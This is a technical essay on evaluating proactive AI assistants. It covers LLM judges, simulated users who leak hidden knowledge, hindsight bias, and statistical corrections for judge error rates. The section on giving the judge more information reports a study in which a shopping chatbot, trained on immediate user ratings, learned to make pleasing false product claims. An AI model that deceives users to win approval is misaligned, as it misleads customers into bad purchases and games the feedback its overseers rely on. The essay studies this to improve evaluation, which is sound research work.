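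In one conversation, the user asks what to include in a streetscape design package and mentions that the project's coordinator is away this week. The unstated need is that somebody has to take over the coordinator's work, and the schedule may slip. One Qwen model raised both problems and passed. GPT-5.5 mainly returned the requested checklist, with a note on items awaiting the coordinator, and received partial credit.

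The planner has information about where the conversation is heading, but it must base the criteria on what the user has revealed so far and write them before the assistant replies. The assistant therefore shouldn't lose points for missing a fact that nobody has mentioned. Under this rule, the clinic criteria for 14:20 could refer to the school's message and the drive, but not to the other parent's message at 14:40.

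The same isolation also protects the conversation histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the assistant's replies when the researchers created these histories, and all 16 models they tested then continued from them. If Gemini had been given the hidden goal, its replies could have passed the later models hints that no real assistant would have had.

Some information can still leak. The planner works from an outline written by another model, which had access to the user's style because a terse user reveals fewer details per message. A planner with access to the goal may also overestimate how clearly a clue points to it, even when it cites only that clue. The researchers had a model from a different family audit the outlines, partly to catch steps that don't follow logically.

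The human check of the judge doesn't address this second problem, because the raters applied the same criteria as the judge. If the criteria require too much, the raters and the judge will agree with each other in marking the reply down.

In a separate study, Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the criteria when writing some of its replies. People preferred these to its ordinary replies in 80% of the 144 comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The comparisons cover only replies given after the user had signalled that the task was finished. The results suggest that the criteria describe something people want, and that an assistant could gain a considerable advantage by seeing them.

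ProactBench's setup is designed to test the first of the three questions, whether the assistant made good use of what it knew. A judge without the user's profile has little basis for deciding whether that user would welcome the help.

### Simulated users who know too much

A user simulator is supposed to answer the question about acceptance, so it has to behave as if it didn't know things that may be in its own prompt. Psychologists call the human difficulty of doing this the curse of knowledge. Zhang measured it in models that play characters in short scenes. Each scene has a twin that differs only in a fact the character can't perceive, such as where somebody has hidden an object. The measure is

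net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact − share that mention the twin's

Guesses should be equally common on both sides and cancel out, so a character that respects the limits scores about 0.

In one set of scenes, the hidden fact is in a private message that the character can't read. Net use in these scenes averaged 72 percentage points across 11 open-weight models. When asked directly, most of these models could correctly state what the character could perceive. In a test with four of the models, changing the hidden fact changed where the characters chose to search by 49 to 63 points. Similarly, a simulated user could get up to leave the clinic because of a message it has not opened.

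Newer proprietary models did much better. Five of the six rarely used speech that the character couldn't hear or understand. But this depended partly on the prompt. When Zhang changed the layout, the character description, the instructions and the question together, net use rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four stayed at or below 1. Testers therefore need to check a simulator in the format the benchmark uses.

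Telling the open-weight models that the character knows only what it can perceive and understand lowered net use, which had been above 80, by about 20 points. This instruction also made the characters withhold more of what they were allowed to say. Replacing each hidden event with whatever the character could observe reduced net use to zero without this side effect. Deleting the event also stopped the leak. However, in the four models that Zhang checked, the characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the prompt described it.

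A simulated user's prompt should include only what the user has noticed, such as the first line of a notification, or "the phone lit up" if the user saw only the light. PARE's shortened notifications follow this principle.

Zhang's models wrote dialogue and didn't grade anything, so the figures don't measure how often a judge makes the same mistake. Predicting a user's reaction is a similar task, though. Describing the user from outside may not help much, because when Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they used hidden facts nearly as often as when they played the character.

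An older paper, *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), tested how simulated conversations change when the models have both characters' private information. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral simulated conversations between two people with private goals. In one version, a single model wrote both sides. In another, each side had its own model, which was given only its own character's goal and secrets. In the third, each side also had its own model, but both models were given both characters' information.

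GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals. The scores were significantly higher when one model wrote both characters, or when two models shared their information, than when each model knew only its own side. Two models that shared information matched the single model's scores on cooperative tasks, such as finding a mutual friend, but not on haggling over a price. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the single model always brought the two sides to a deal when haggling.

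If one model writes both the offer and the user's answer, or if the simulated user can read the assistant's reasons, the acceptance rate will probably be too high. The tester would then miss offers that fail because the user doesn't understand what prompted them.

### Reasons to give the judge more information

Withholding information has its own drawback, because a user's approval in the moment can be a poor guide to whether a suggestion helps. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a shopping chatbot that can see product features hidden from the customer. When trained on ratings that evaluators gave straight after the conversation, the chatbot learned to make pleasing false claims, for example that a television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings from evaluators who had first seen a simulated outcome. A language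 model played the evaluator in both cases.

They then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who rated their satisfaction twice. Between the two ratings, those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Utility | Regret rate |
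|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A judge that perfectly predicted those first ratings would have missed nearly all of the difference between the chatbots.

Liang and colleagues explain this by separating two estimates of value. In simplified form, if U(s) is the value to the user when the world is in state s, then

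value in foresight = average of U(s) over the states the user believes possible

value in hindsight = average of U(s) over the states a separate model of the world considers possible

The assistant's words can change the user's beliefs, and therefore the first average, without changing the facts. Suppose the assistant added "Nobody else can go" to alert A without knowing whether it was true. If the user believed it, the alert would seem to be worth 10 − 2 = 8. Its expected value would still be 6, because the probability that nobody else can go is still 0.8.

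These results don't justify marking the alert down for the message at 14:40. In the shopping test, the outcome revealed a fact the chatbot already had when it gave its advice, so a bad outcome could expose a false claim. But in the clinic case, the assistant could not have known that the other parent would go. Penalising that alert would teach the assistant to avoid interruptions that were worth the risk.

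The hindsight average also covers many possible outcomes, while a script contains only one. A tester could approximate this average by having a model write several continuations from the record at 14:20 and having the judge score the alert in each. If four out of five continuations have nobody else who can go, the scores average +6. This works only to the extent that other parents step in as often in the continuations as they do in reality.

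*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) offers weaker support for checking outcomes. In that study, a judge gave its highest rank to the system whose interventions had the worst outcomes. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for fluent advice that recommends too much. They tested one family of judges on one task, and they defined what counted as a good outcome themselves.

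Facts about the correct answer can also help a judge. *Gained in Translation* (2026) gave this privileged information to judges of multilingual reasoning. The judges became more accurate and better at recognising correct reasoning even when the final answer was wrong. Their preferences were also more consistent, with fewer cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Judges of proactive suggestions show a similar contrast. ProMemAgent's judge, which is given the intended reminder, agreed with people far more often than GPT-4o did when judging ProactiveBench without an answer key. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the answer key alone, but a tester who removes every reference may end up with a judge that approves everything. The judge's prompt can still include facts the assistant could have found, such as a stored memory.

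### Judging the record up to the moment

If the judge is grading whether a suggestion was reasonable, the simplest remedy is to show it only the events recorded up to the moment the assistant made the suggestion. HALO already limits its assistants' input this way, and a tester can build the judge's prompt from the same events.

The safest source is a copy of the device state saved at 14:20. Sorting the log by time and deleting everything after 14:20 can leave later information in place. A calendar entry may show its latest version, with a note added at 16:00. A summary of the day may include the pickup, and a scenario file named "false alarm at school" reveals the outcome. A message sent at 14:18 that reached the phone at 14:25 also has to be removed. If the question requires it, the judge can see the direct result of the assistant's action, such as whether a message went out, but not the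 user's later reaction.

Telling the judge to ignore later events is less reliable than removing them from the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see scores from an earlier evaluation. The paper tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the influence of the earlier scores. Earlier scores differ from later events, but in both cases the instruction would have to stop visible information from influencing the judge.

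The judge's explanation may not reveal the problem either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges favoured answers labelled as written by an "expert" over those labelled "human", and "human" over "LLM", but often did not mention the labels in their explanations. A judge could likewise reject alert A because of the message at 14:40 and write only that the user was in a medical appointment.

To see how the extra facts affect the verdict, a tester can have the judge answer the same question about the same output twice, once with only the record up to the moment of the suggestion and once with the extra facts added. It also helps to repeat the first version, because some verdicts may change even when the prompt doesn't.

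Suppose a judge decides whether each of 200 alerts was reasonable when the assistant sent it. It approves 140 on the shortened record and 120 on the full one, so the approval rate falls by 10 percentage points. But many more than 20 verdicts could have changed. If 35 approvals became rejections and 15 rejections became approvals, 50 verdicts changed, or 25%. If repeating the shortened version changes only 10 verdicts, the extra facts in the full record probably caused most of the 50 changes. Reporting the changes in each direction shows how many reasonable alerts the judge rejected because they turned out badly, and how many poor ones it approved because they turned out well.

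What the difference means depends on the question. The answer to "Was it reasonable at 14:20?" shouldn't change when the judge learns about 14:40, so every systematic change is an error. The answer to "Did it turn out to be useful?" should change. In the clinic example, full knowledge raises the alert's value from 6 to 8 in four cases out of five and lowers it from 6 to −2 in the fifth, and these differences average zero:

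0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0

An average far from zero over many moments suggests that the test contains an unrealistic mix of outcomes, or that the judge's forecasts from the shortened record are too high or too low.

The same method can test for hindsight bias, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines as the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it occurred. The paper compares a model's estimates with and without knowledge of the true value to see whether that knowledge shifts them towards it. For alert A, the tester would ask the judge how likely it was, at 14:20, that nobody else could go. If the judge answers 0.8 on the shortened record and 0.5 on the full one, knowing the outcome has reduced its estimate of the alert's expected value from 6 to 3. No published experiment appears to have tested judges of proactive suggestions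 this way, so the size of the bias is unknown.

For the question about acceptance, the shortened record needs to be cut again so that it contains only the suggestion and what the user had seen or otherwise knew. If the judge approves "Leave by 14:35" when given the device's record but rejects it when given the user's, the alert needs to mention the school. If the judge approves the message about Sam's location only when given the location data, the tester has reason to ask users how they would feel about receiving such a message.

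## Checking a judge and correcting its scores

A benchmark usually reports the share of an assistant's outputs that the judge approved, which can be far from the share that people would accept. To account for the difference, a tester can collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs, measure how often the judge correctly approves and how often it correctly rejects, test the judge for known biases, correct the score, and report how uncertain the result is.

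### Collecting human verdicts

The sample used to check a judge should include cases where the assistant made an offer and cases where it stayed silent, both when the user needed help and when they didn't. ProactiveBench's trained judge made all ten of its errors on cases of silence, so a sample of offers alone would have shown no errors.

The log shows whether the assistant made an offer, but only the raters can judge whether the user needed one. A practical approach is to sample offers and silences separately at random until the raters have accepted and rejected enough of each. This takes longer when good outputs are rare. If raters accept 24% of outputs, finding 60 accepted ones takes about 250 verdicts.

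The judge's verdicts must not influence which outputs are sampled for raters to check. If raters checked only outputs the judge had approved, every output they rejected would be a false approval, and the judge's measured rate of correct rejection would be zero however good it was.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing a judge on a small pilot set that mixes random and difficult cases. Those cases should stay out of the sample used to measure the judge's errors. If a tester has adjusted the prompt until the judge handles the pilot cases, its error rate on them will be misleadingly low. The pilot set also contains too many difficult cases to represent ordinary moments.

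The tester then counts correct approvals and correct rejections, and runs the tests for verbosity bias, self-preference and the effect of privileged context. The bias tests help show whether the same pair of error rates can be used for every assistant. A judge that favours long text will wrongly approve more of a wordy assistant's offers, so that assistant needs its own error rates.

### The correction formula

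Let TPR be the judge's rate of correct approval (among outputs that people accept) and TNR its rate of correct rejection (among those they reject). If people would accept a share p of an assistant's outputs, the judge approves a fraction TPR of those and a fraction 1 − TNR of the rest. Its observed approval rate is therefore

p_obs = p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − TNR)

Solving for p gives

p = (p_obs + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

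*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

ProactiveBench's trained judge correctly approved 56 of 60 outputs and correctly rejected 54 of 60, so TPR is 0.933 and TNR is 0.90. If it approves 30% of a new assistant's outputs, the corrected rate is

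p = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.833 = 24%

The raw score is too high here because most of the outputs are bad and the judge accepts some of them. With the same error rates, the raw score would be correct at a true acceptance rate of 60% and too low above that. An assistant whose outputs people accepted 90% of the time would get a raw score of 85%.

The benchmark's GPT-4o judge approved all 60 acceptable outputs but rejected only one of the 60 unacceptable ones, so the correction's denominator is 1 + 0.017 − 1 = 0.017. GPT-4o would therefore approve 98.3% of an assistant's outputs if all were bad and 100% if all were good. An observed approval rate of 99.0% would give a corrected score of 40%, and 99.5% would give 70%. That half-point difference could easily be due to chance, so no correction is usable. An observed rate of 30% would give −4,100%, which shows that the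 error rates can't apply to that assistant.

### When few outputs deserve approval

A judge that is right about 90% of the time can still be wrong in about half of its approvals if few outputs deserve approval. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs and only 100 deserve approval. The trained judge approves about 93 of those 100, but it also approves 90 of the 900 bad ones, so 49% of its 183 approvals are wrong. If half of the outputs deserved approval, fewer than 10% of its approvals would be wrong.

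The correction formula turns the raw score of 18.3% back into 10%, but it doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. If a developer used the judge to decide which suggestions appear on a phone, about half of the suggestions shown would be unwelcome, even though the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly.

Good suggestions are likely to be rare for assistants that watch a device all day, because most moments call for no help. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs measures the judge's true positive and true negative rates efficiently, but it makes the judge's approvals look more reliable than they would be in use.

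### How uncertain the corrected score is

Sixty outputs are too few to measure an error rate precisely. A 95% interval for 54 correct rejections out of 60 runs from about 80% to 95%. The observed 30% would become 14% after correction if the true TNR were 80%, and 28% if it were 95%.

The other measurements add uncertainty too. In simplified form, the margin of error that Lee and colleagues use is

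margin = 1.96 · √[ p_obs(1 − p_obs)/n + (1 − p)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of outputs in the labelled sample that people rejected and accepted. The full version includes slight adjustments for small samples. For the trained judge and an approval rate of 30% on 1,000 outputs, it gives an interval from 14% to 31%. Having the judge grade a million outputs would narrow that interval only from 17 to about 15.5 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 120 human verdicts.

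When most outputs are bad, errors in TNR affect the result more than errors in TPR, so additional human verdicts help most on outputs that people reject. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot sample, such as ten outputs that people accept and ten that they reject, to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, their rule assigns about 88 of the 120 labels to rejected outputs, which would narrow the interval to about 15 points. Measuring a TNR of 90% to within 5 points either way takes roughly 140 rejected outputs.

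### Why one correction may not suit every assistant

The formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new assistant's outputs as on the labelled sample. This can fail when the judge's accuracy depends on whether the assistant made an offer or stayed silent. ProactiveBench's trained judge, for example, was right about every offer but approved only 26 of 30 warranted silences and rejected only 24 of 30 missed needs.

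Suppose one assistant always makes an offer and another always stays silent, and people accept 24% of each one's outputs. If the judge makes errors at these rates, it approves 24% of the first assistant's outputs and 36% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the pooled rates gives 17% and 31%, which widens the gap from 12 points to 14 even though the assistants are equally good. Using separate error rates for offers and silence would give 24% for both.

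A judge's error rates can differ between models even when every output is of the same kind. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to biology questions. The judge's true positive rate plus its true negative rate, minus 1, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, whose true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

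| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and still produced an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

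Fiedler therefore recommends measuring TPR + TNR − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ before applying the same correction to all of them. But this check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two values did not clearly differ and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. If two assistants are close, a benchmark needs separate human labels for each to show which is better.

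A comparison between two assistants is more precise when both are tested on the same moments. To calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores, the tester can repeatedly draw moments at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference each time. Each drawn moment should include both assistants' outputs so that they stay paired. If several moments come from one scenario, the tester should draw whole scenarios, because a judge that misinterprets a scenario may make the same error at every moment in it.

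### Combining a few human verdicts with many from the judge

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without using TPR or TNR. The tester draws a random sample of an assistant's outputs for people to grade, measures how far the judge's approval rate on that sample is from theirs, and subtracts the difference from its approval rate on the other outputs:

p = p_obs − (judge's approval rate in the sample − people's acceptance rate in the sample)

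Suppose the judge approves 30% of 1,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 120, it approves 37 and people accept 29, so its approval rate there is 6.7 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 30% gives a corrected score of 23.3%.

A tuned version controls how much the judge contributes:

p = people's acceptance rate in the sample + λ · (p_obs − judge's approval rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human verdicts. The tester chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval. Here that is about 0.65, which gives 23.6%.

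Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the plain method is more precise than the correction formula whenever the judge is imperfect, and that the tuned version is the most precise of the three. The table shows the results of their variance formulas for ProactiveBench's two judges, assuming that people accept 24% of outputs and have graded a random sample of 120, and that only the judge has graded another 1,000.

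| Method | Margin of error, trained judge | Margin of error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±7.6 points | ±7.6 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.1 points | ±127 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| Tuned version | ±5.2 points | ±7.6 points |

With the trained judge, the tuned version is as precise as using about 260 human verdicts alone. With GPT-4o, it is barely more precise than using the 120 human verdicts alone, but it doesn't break down as the correction formula does.

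The methods rank in the same order on real data. Chen and colleagues used people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers and treated a random 10% as the labelled sample, which left 41 to 49 votes for each pair of models. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version and 76 to 96 with the correction formula. For some pairs, intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true win rate.

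The main drawback of prediction-powered inference is that the labelled outputs have to be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. ProactiveBench's 120 entries aren't a random sample of a new assistant's outputs, because people accepted half of them. On those entries the trained judge approved 62 outputs and people accepted 60, so the judge seems only 1.7 percentage points too generous. Subtracting this from the new assistant's 30% approval rate gives 28.3%, whereas the correction formula gives 24%.

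Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because it remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, provided that TPR and TNR stay the same. That condition is doubtful for proactive assistants, which differ in how often they stay silent, how much they write and which model they run on. The tuned version is usually the better choice for a tester who can label a new random sample for each assistant. The correction formula is useful when only older labels are available and there is evidence that the error rates have not changed.

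Sometimes it is better to use the human verdicts alone and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction formula gives a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone, assuming that the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. If the judge's true positive and true negative rates are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the formula to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on pairs of chatbot answers was accurate enough for the formula to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

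### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Before relying on a judge, a tester may want to know whether it is at least as good as another human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 outputs. The test sets aside one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the others.

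Suppose raters 1 and 2 accept alert A in the clinic, rater 3 rejects it, and the judge accepts it. When rater 3 is set aside, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and rater 3 agrees with neither, so the judge does better. When rater 1 is set aside, raters 2 and 3 disagree. The judge and rater 1 both match only rater 2, and the tie counts in favour of both.

Let ρ_judge be the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and ρ_rater the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if a statistical test supports

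ρ_judge > ρ_rater − ε

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, they let the judge replace the human raters if it beats at least half of them.

A judge can look better by its agreement rate than when it is compared with individual experts. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts 68% of the time but did not beat any of them.

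A judge that never rejects anything can still pass if nearly all outputs are good. Suppose three raters all accept the same 95 outputs and reject the same five, and the judge accepts all 100. Then ρ_rater is 1 and ρ_judge is 0.95, so with ε = 0.2 the judge beats every rater. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for such unbalanced data. Using a sample with enough rejected outputs and reporting TNR separately would also reveal that the judge never rejects anything.

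The test treats the other raters' verdicts as the standard, so it can't show whether users would agree. Careless raters can make a judge look good, which is why the researchers ask testers to report how well the raters agree with each other. The test also needs several verdicts on each output, so nobody can apply it to HALO's published labels. A judge can be as good as a typical rater and still be too lenient, so passing the test doesn't make the benchmark's average correct.

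### How much better design helps

Training on human verdicts has the largest measured effect on judges of proactive suggestions. On ProactiveBench, it raised TPR + TNR − 1 for the small Llama model from 0.10 to 0.83, which is high enough to make correcting the judge's scores practical. It helped much less with HALO's finer distinctions. Training doesn't remove preferences that the raters share, and it may not carry over to an assistant that makes new kinds of mistakes.

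Putting a few human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt takes less work. Calderon and colleagues tried this with four examples on tasks unrelated to proactive help. On ratings of summaries, the average share of raters that GPT-4o-mini beat rose from 0% to 77%. On ratings of emotional support, the share that GPT-4o beat fell from 55% to 3%. A tester therefore has to repeat the human check after adding examples.

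Panels of judges have a weaker record. Calderon and colleagues combined several Gemini and GPT models from 2024, with different prompts, by majority vote. They measured how often each judge did at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. The full panel beat the best single judge on one of five datasets, by 0.73 to 0.70, and lost to it on the other four by 0.03 to 0.13. This comparison somewhat favours single judges, because the best one was picked after the results were known. A panel of models from different families can dilute one model's preference for its own family, but not a bias that most members share.

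A program can use rules to check facts such as the 14:35 deadline and the missing permission in the clinic example, and polite wording doesn't affect the result. These two rules would let the café list (D) through, because it breaks neither. KnowU-Bench's check doesn't measure how rules affect accuracy.

Repeated scoring reduces random variation between runs but not a consistent bias. Suppose a judge approves a particular unneeded offer in 90% of runs. Averaging many runs gives a score near 0.9, and taking the majority vote of five runs raises the chance of a false approval to 99%.

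Probabilistic scoring uses information that a single score discards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and ordinary grading keeps only one. Suppose a judge gives alert A a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5. It gives another alert a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. Both alerts receive a 4 if the program keeps the likeliest score, but their averages are

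0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on a 100-point scale and converts the result back to the original scale. To compare two answers directly, it adds the judge's probabilities from both orders. The paper tests the approach on answers to chatbot questions, with human-checked labels.

| Judge | Scores that contradict direct comparisons | Correct direct comparisons |
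|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

For the two larger judges, consistency improved much more than accuracy. Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from how Wang and colleagues count ties. The ordinary method declares a tie when the judge picks a different answer after the two swap places, and a tie counts as wrong if people preferred one answer. A method that produces fewer ties gets some of these cases right even by guessing.

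The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. It can't help when the judge is confidently wrong. If a model wrongly assigns a 99% probability to approving the café list, the average is still an approval.

### What a benchmark should report about its judge

Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for documenting a model judge, from the purpose of the evaluation to the harm that wrong results could cause. They developed the questions around text summaries, safety training and data labelling, and caution that these don't cover every use. The questions ask how the tester validated the judge, but they don't specifically require TPR, TNR or a corrected score. Fiedler's reporting guidance covers these. A benchmark for proactive suggestions also needs to describe the device context and how the judge handles silence. Together, these requirements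 give the following list:

- what the judge decides, whose verdict it is meant to reproduce, how many people graded each output and how often they agreed;
- the judge's model family, version, size and settings, the date of access, the full prompt and the way the program turns a reply into a score;
- the device context in the prompt, the time at which it ends, and any user profile, later event or reference answer;
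- the other judges and prompts the testers tried, their results, and the reason for stopping;
- counts of correct and incorrect verdicts for needed help, unneeded help, missed needs and warranted silence, separately for each assistant where possible;
- the results of the bias tests;
- the raw score, the corrected score, the correction method and an interval, with a statement of which sources of uncertainty it includes;
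- known limitations, and when the testers will check the judge again.

The date of access matters because a company can update or withdraw a hosted model without notice. A new version may be stricter or more lenient, so the old error rates no longer apply. In the ProMemAgent check, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than GPT-5-mini. The results of discarded judges matter because a tester who tries 20 prompts and reports only the best will probably overstate how well that prompt agrees with people, unless a fresh sample confirms the result.

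For the worked example, a report might read: "The judge approved 30% of 1,000 outputs. Correcting for its error rates, estimated from 120 human-labelled outputs, gives 24%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 31%. The labelled outputs came from other assistants, which adds uncertainty that the interval does not include." If TPR + TNR − 1 is close to zero, as with ProactiveBench's GPT-4o judge, the benchmark should instead report human verdicts on a random sample of the assistant's outputs and leave the judge's score out of the ranking.
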